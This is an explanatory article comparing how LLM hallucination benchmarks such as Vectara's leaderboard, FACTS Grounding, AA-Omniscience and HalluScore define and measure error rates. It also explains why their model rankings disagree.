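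Rates varied widely by topic, with 60% for maths and number problems, 60% for dates and calendars, and 42% for questions about AI. These figures are less certain than the overall rate. With 24 topics, the average topic had about 33 responses, and at that size a rate of 60% would have a margin of error of about 17 points. Ren and colleagues also assigned topics by the first question alone, so the second question may have been on a different topic.

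The sample is closer to ordinary use than invented questions would be, but it isn't a random sample of what people ask. It includes only English conversations with exactly two questions of moderate length. Within each topic, the researchers chose the most typical conversations, which may have left out unusual and difficult requests. They excluded clusters dominated by stories or code because these are hard to judge objectively. Ivanov and colleagues also removed replies that looked like code, so neither study's rate applies to programming assistants.

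### Differences that remain within one scheme

The high rate for data-to-text in *RAGTruth* could result from the guidelines, since the rule about empty fields applied only to that task. This rule accounts for 18% of all marked spans in data-to-text and 59% of those in GPT-4's data-to-text outputs. The label for additions that may be true covers 29% of the marked spans in answers to questions, compared with 10% in data-to-text and 8% in summaries.

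A stricter comparison leaves out both kinds of span, assuming that none has both labels. GPT-4's errors per hundred words in data-to-text then fall from 0.27 to about 0.09, only slightly above the 0.07 for its summaries, and those in its answers to questions fall to 0.04. Data-to-text still has the highest rate for all six models and, for the six together, about three times as many errors per response as questions do. Data-to-text therefore has more separate errors regardless of these two rules, although its share of wrong words was no higher than for questions.

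Whether questions or summaries have more errors depends on the model. The structured data may not have caused the extra errors in data-to-text, because the instructions also differed between tasks. For data-to-text, the models had to write 100 to 200 words and cover the details in the reviews. For questions, they could avoid an error by replying that the passages didn't contain the answer.

Error rates can differ more between kinds of data than between tasks. In Kasner and Dušek's study, the weather forecasts averaged more than eight errors each. The Wikidata descriptions averaged about 0.1 incorrect statements and 1.0 uncheckable ones. Incorrect statements were probably rare because the simple inputs left little to misread, and the uncheckable ones probably came from details the models added. The forecasts were also the longest texts, which explains part of the gap.

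The crowdworkers and GPT-4 largely agreed on this pattern, even though they often marked different words. Their error counts correlated at 0.26 for individual words, 0.52 for whole texts and 0.93 for the averages in each domain. The last figure is high partly because some categories of error were common in every domain and others rare. Still, annotators who disagree about particular words seem able to reach similar conclusions about which kinds of data cause the most errors.

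## How error rates vary between models

In September 2026 OpenAI reported a hallucination rate of 2% for its new model, GPT-6 Astra. Two months later the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured a rate of 59% for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because Artificial Analysis leaves out every question a model answers correctly, which makes its rates much higher than a share of all answers would be.

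OpenAI's own figure for GPT-6 Astra also changed on the day of the release. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the announcement and found a rate of 4.2% early in the afternoon and 2% by 5:20 p.m. The rate for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 12.2% to 9.4% at the same time. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of how the available model performed. GPT-6 Astra had the lower rate in both versions, so comparing models within a single test is a safer way to find out whether newer ones make fewer errors.

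### Summaries checked against a document

The software company Vectara has run a leaderboard for summaries since 2023. It gives every model the same unpublished articles to summarise. Vectara's own detector, HHEM, scores each summary between 0 and 1, and any summary below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The leaderboard reports a response error rate, so a summary that scores just below 0.5 counts as much as one that gets everything wrong.

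The first version of Vectara's hallucination leaderboard used 1,000 articles, and the best models eventually had nearly the same scores. According to a summary by Plushcap, Vectara then switched to more than 7,700 articles, some of them longer and more complex, from fields such as law, medicine and finance. The new articles show the differences between models more clearly, but error rates from before and after the switch aren't comparable.

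DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard* page lists over 100 models and was last updated on 11 May 2026. A CodingFleet snapshot from the same month, which predates the autumn 2026 models, lists hallucination rates of 9.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 10.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 10.8% for Kimi K2.6 and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7.

The smallest and oldest of the three Claude models had the lowest error rate, and the largest and newest had the highest. With 7,700 summaries per model, chance alone would shift a rate by only about 0.7 points either way, so the gap between Haiku and Opus is probably not luck. However, detector errors could explain most of it, for example if HHEM wrongly flagged 5% of Opus's sound summaries and 3% of Haiku's. Opus would also get a higher rate if its claims were as accurate as Haiku's but its summaries were longer. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness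 in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Vectara's own researchers, Tamber, Bao and colleagues, cite the limitations of current detectors as a reason for developing a second way to measure faithfulness.

### Long answers from supplied documents

Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding is a harder version of the same kind of task. According to The Decoder's description of the first edition, the documents can be up to 32,000 tokens long (about 20,000 words), and the tasks include summarising, answering questions and rephrasing. People wrote and checked the tasks, leaving out any that needed creativity, expert knowledge or mathematics. Several models judge each response, and the final score is the average of their verdicts across all responses. Higher scores are better.

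In December 2025 the test became one of four in a larger suite. The other three cover questions about images, questions answered from memory, and questions answered with a search engine. Google DeepMind (2025) tested 15 models, and Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall score, 68.8%.

Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall score, but on tasks based on supplied documents it scored 69.0%, lower than the 74.2% of its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each score has a margin of error of about two points. Gemini 3 Pro's overall lead came from other parts of the test, such as questions answered from memory (76%) and questions answered with search (84%).

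The 31% is about three times the rate on Vectara's leaderboard for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a slightly later model. Part of the difference may come from longer documents and answers, which leave more room for error, but the two tests also use different judges.

### Factual questions without a source

AA-Omniscience tests whether a model can recall facts and whether it declines to answer when it can't. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version has 3,000 questions, and each model gets one attempt at each, without tools such as web search. The questions cover business, the humanities and social sciences, science and mathematics, health, law, and software engineering.

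An answer can be right, wrong, partly right or declined. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + declined)

This is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions the model didn't answer correctly. The firm also publishes accuracy, which is the share of all questions answered correctly, and a net score, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. Declining to answer doesn't change the net score.

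Suppose two models answer 100 questions each, with no partly right answers.

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 60 | 40 |
| Wrong | 24 | 6 |
| Declined | 16 | 54 |
| Hallucination rate | 24 ÷ 40 = 60% | 6 ÷ 60 = 10% |
| Wrong answers, out of all questions | 24% | 6% |
| Wrong answers, out of attempted questions | 24 ÷ 84 = 29% | 6 ÷ 46 = 13% |
| Net score | 36 | 34 |

A hallucination rate of 60% doesn't mean that 60% of the answers are wrong. The rate can rise when a model improves. If Model A correctly answered ten of the questions it had declined, it would have 70 right, 24 wrong and 6 declined. Its hallucination rate would rise to 80%, although the number of wrong answers would stay the same.

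The two models have almost the same net score, so the choice between them depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer did twice as much harm as a right answer did good, Model A would score 12 and Model B would score 28. Artificial Analysis also combines the results in its overall index of model ability, where accuracy has a weight of 10% and the hallucination rate, subtracted from 100%, has a weight of 5%. Model A would earn 8.0 points and Model B 8.5, so the index would put Model B ahead even though Model A has a slightly higher net score.

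### The autumn 2026 results

The October figures come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1* and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The November figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Entries with "about" or a range are calculated from the published figures.

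| Model and effort setting | Hallucination rate | Right, out of all questions | Wrong, out of all questions | Net score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1, max | about 69% | 68% | about 22% | 46 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, max | 59% | about two thirds or more | about a fifth at most | |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 50% | about 65% | about 17% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11% | about 59% | about 5% | 54 |
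| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% | less than half | 2–4% | 46 at most |

The entries for GPT-6.2 Astra are based on the assumption that it got at least as many questions right as Opus 5.5, since only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate than Astra. GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model, had a hallucination rate of 55% at max effort.

The models that answer the most questions correctly also guess the most. Out of every hundred questions, Fable 5.1 answered about nine more correctly than Carbon, but also about 17 more incorrectly. Someone who checks every answer might still prefer Fable 5.1, but Carbon would be safer for someone who acts on the answers without checking them.

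A low hallucination rate alone doesn't show that a model is useful, since the model may decline most questions. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate on the first version of the test, at 1%.

Net scores have improved. In November 2025, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models scored above zero, with Gemini 3 Pro first at 13, though Artificial Analysis (2025) counted three above zero. Artificial Analysis reported that by September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the same version of the benchmark with 44. The October version dropped questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it than on the earlier version.

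Part of the progress comes from better knowledge. The highest accuracy on the first version rose from 57% in Artificial Analysis' spring 2026 results to 67% in September. The rest comes from models declining to answer more often. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that this model's hallucination rate was 38 percentage points below Gemini 3 Pro's. A change that large between two closely related models probably reflects differences in when they decline to answer more than differences in knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) also lists fewer hallucinations as one of two reasons for that model's gains. Carbon, which followed a month later, had a higher hallucination rate than Argon but also more knowledge.

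The scores don't seem to come from memorising the test. Artificial Analysis publishes some of the questions and keeps others private. Across 86 models, the average difference in net score between the two sets was 0.2 points.

### Seventeen models on Arabic questions

Another recent comparison, *HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026), used human annotators to judge 17 models' answers to 827 Arabic questions. Many of the questions are designed to mislead, such as "When did Saudi Arabia gain independence from colonial rule?", which wrongly assumes that the country was a colony. The annotators counted confident false statements as hallucinations, but not cautious answers or "I don't know". The HalluScoring 2026 competition later reused the labels.

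| Model | Factual hallucinations | Average words per answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 33% | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36% | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 41% | 10 |
| o4-mini | 46% | 9 |
| Grok 4 Fast, reasoning | 53% | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55% | 20 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58% | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58% | 22 |
| Qwen3 235B | 59% | 11 |
| Qwen3 80B | 61% | 10 |
| Grok 4 | 65% | 14 |
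| Allam | 69% | 9 |
| Fanar | 79% | 11 |
| o3 | 80% | 5 |
| Jais | 80% | 8 |
| Noon | 85% | 12 |

These models date from 2025 or earlier. The rates are far above what a user would meet on ordinary questions, because the test questions were selected for difficulty. Alansari and Luqman tried 1,153 questions on the same 17 models and kept only the 327 on which at least three models hallucinated. They then wrote 500 more questions of the kinds that had caused hallucinations. On each of the 826 questions they dropped, at most two models hallucinated, so the average rate on those questions was no higher than 12%.

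Four of the five weakest models are Allam, Fanar, Jais and Noon, which their developers built for Arabic. They have only 7 to 9 billion parameters each, so their size may matter more than their specialisation. GPT-5's hallucination rate was 16 points lower than GPT-4o's, but o3, which came out between them, had almost twice GPT-4o's rate. Declining to answer doesn't count as a hallucination, so some models may have lower rates because they decline more often, not because they answer more questions correctly. The published rates don't separate correct answers from declined ones.

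Alansari and Luqman also measured the overlap between models' hallucinations, dividing the number of questions on which both models hallucinated by the number on which at least one did. GPT-5's overlap with most other models was below 35%. They concluded that the questions GPT-5 fails on are more distinct, but the low overlap may only show that GPT-5 made fewer errors. GPT-5 hallucinated on 25% of the questions and Noon on 85%, so their overlap could not exceed 30% even if Noon hallucinated on every question that GPT-5 did.

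### Reasoning and answer length

Models that reason before they answer did not consistently do better in HalluScore. Grok 4 Fast with reasoning hallucinated less than Grok 4, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, hallucinated slightly more than DeepSeek-V3. The two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, were 34 points apart.

Grok 4 hallucinated on 541 questions and the reasoning model paired with it on 438. Based on the published overlaps, about 392 of these questions were the same, so the reasoning model avoided about 150 of Grok 4's errors and made about 45 new ones. By the same calculation, DeepSeek-R1 avoided about 85 of V3's errors and made about 110 new ones. Neither comparison isolates the effect of reasoning, because the models in each pair also differ in other ways.

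Extra reasoning effort also made little difference at the top of AA-Omniscience. Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly at max effort and 67% one setting lower. In September, GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44 at high effort and 43 one setting higher.

In HalluScore, models that wrote longer answers didn't tend to have higher error rates. Claude Opus 4 wrote the longest answers and had the second-lowest rate, while o3 wrote the shortest and had one of the highest. All the models were told to answer briefly, so this doesn't show whether the same is true of long texts.

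Length may matter more for false details added to answers that are otherwise correct. The annotators found these in about 4% of Grok 4's answers, 3% of the two Claude models' and almost none of o3's. (The paper prints the figures as 0.04%, 0.03% and 0.00%, but they must be proportions, because 0.01% of 827 answers is less than a tenth of an answer.) Alansari and Luqman suggest that wordier models add more unsupported details. This kind of error can also occur only when the main point of an answer is acceptable, which was much less often the case for Grok 4 than for Claude Opus 4. Among those answers, about one in nine of Grok 4's had a false detail, compared with about one in 22 of Claude Opus 4's.

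### Whether the rankings agree

| Test | What the model works from | What the rate or score divides by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vectara's leaderboard | An article to summarise | All summaries |
| FACTS Grounding | A document of up to about 20,000 words | All responses |
| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | Its own knowledge | Questions not answered correctly |
| HalluScore | Its own knowledge, with many trick questions | All questions |

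The published rankings share too few models for a meaningful correlation, but several models did well on one test and badly on another. In late 2025 Gemini 3 Pro led both AA-Omniscience and the overall FACTS ranking, but it was worse than its predecessor at keeping to supplied documents. The Decoder reported in its headline on the AA-Omniscience results that hallucination rates remained high. Grok 4 was one of four models out of 40 with a positive score on AA-Omniscience, but it came twelfth of 17 in HalluScore.

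Even within AA-Omniscience, a different model led on each of three measures in October 2026. Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, Fable 5.1 the highest accuracy and Carbon the best net score. Competing companies can therefore each correctly advertise the most reliable model by using different measures.

The evidence for improvement is strongest for factual questions. Newer models answer more of these correctly, and some decline more often instead of giving a wrong answer. For text written from a document, the comparisons between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro and between the Claude models suggest that newer models have higher error rates, but these comparisons cover few models and none from autumn 2026.

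Hallucination rates also don't count omissions. On a test of questions about software, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol because it was more likely to leave out key facts. Harvey LAB-AA, Artificial Analysis' version of a legal benchmark, checks for both omissions and hallucinations. It requires each piece of work to meet every criterion, so a model can't do well by writing very little, and it gives no credit for work that contains a material hallucination.

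### Who judges the answers

Most of these rankings use automatic judges. Vectara uses a single detector, and FACTS uses a panel of models. When AA-Omniscience v1.1 launched in October, 86 models had each answered 3,000 questions, and grading those 258,000 answers by hand would have been impractical. Checking a short answer against a known one is easier than checking a summary, so the AA-Omniscience verdicts are probably more reliable.

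The HalluScoring competition shows that detecting hallucinations is hard without a reference answer. The organisers, Alansari and colleagues, tested detectors on some of HalluScore's human labels. They measured the chance that a detector gives a hallucinated answer a higher risk score than a sound one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best detector scored 0.77. The rules limited detectors to 13 billion parameters and banned web searches, so larger judges with access to the evidence should do better. A detector that scores 0.77 could easily rank two models with similar error rates in the wrong order.

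Human judgement of whole answers, as in HalluScore, avoids this problem but doesn't identify which words are wrong. For the competition's second dataset, HalluTruthQA, people marked and explained spans in answers to 4,000 questions. All the answers come from Fanar, so the spans can't be used to compare models.

To compare the autumn 2026 models in this way, people would have to mark errors in each model's answers to the same questions. Kasner and colleagues paid crowdworkers about 50 cents per output. At that price, it would cost about $4,500 to have three people each mark 300 outputs per model from ten models. A trustworthy comparison would need more careful annotators and would cost more.
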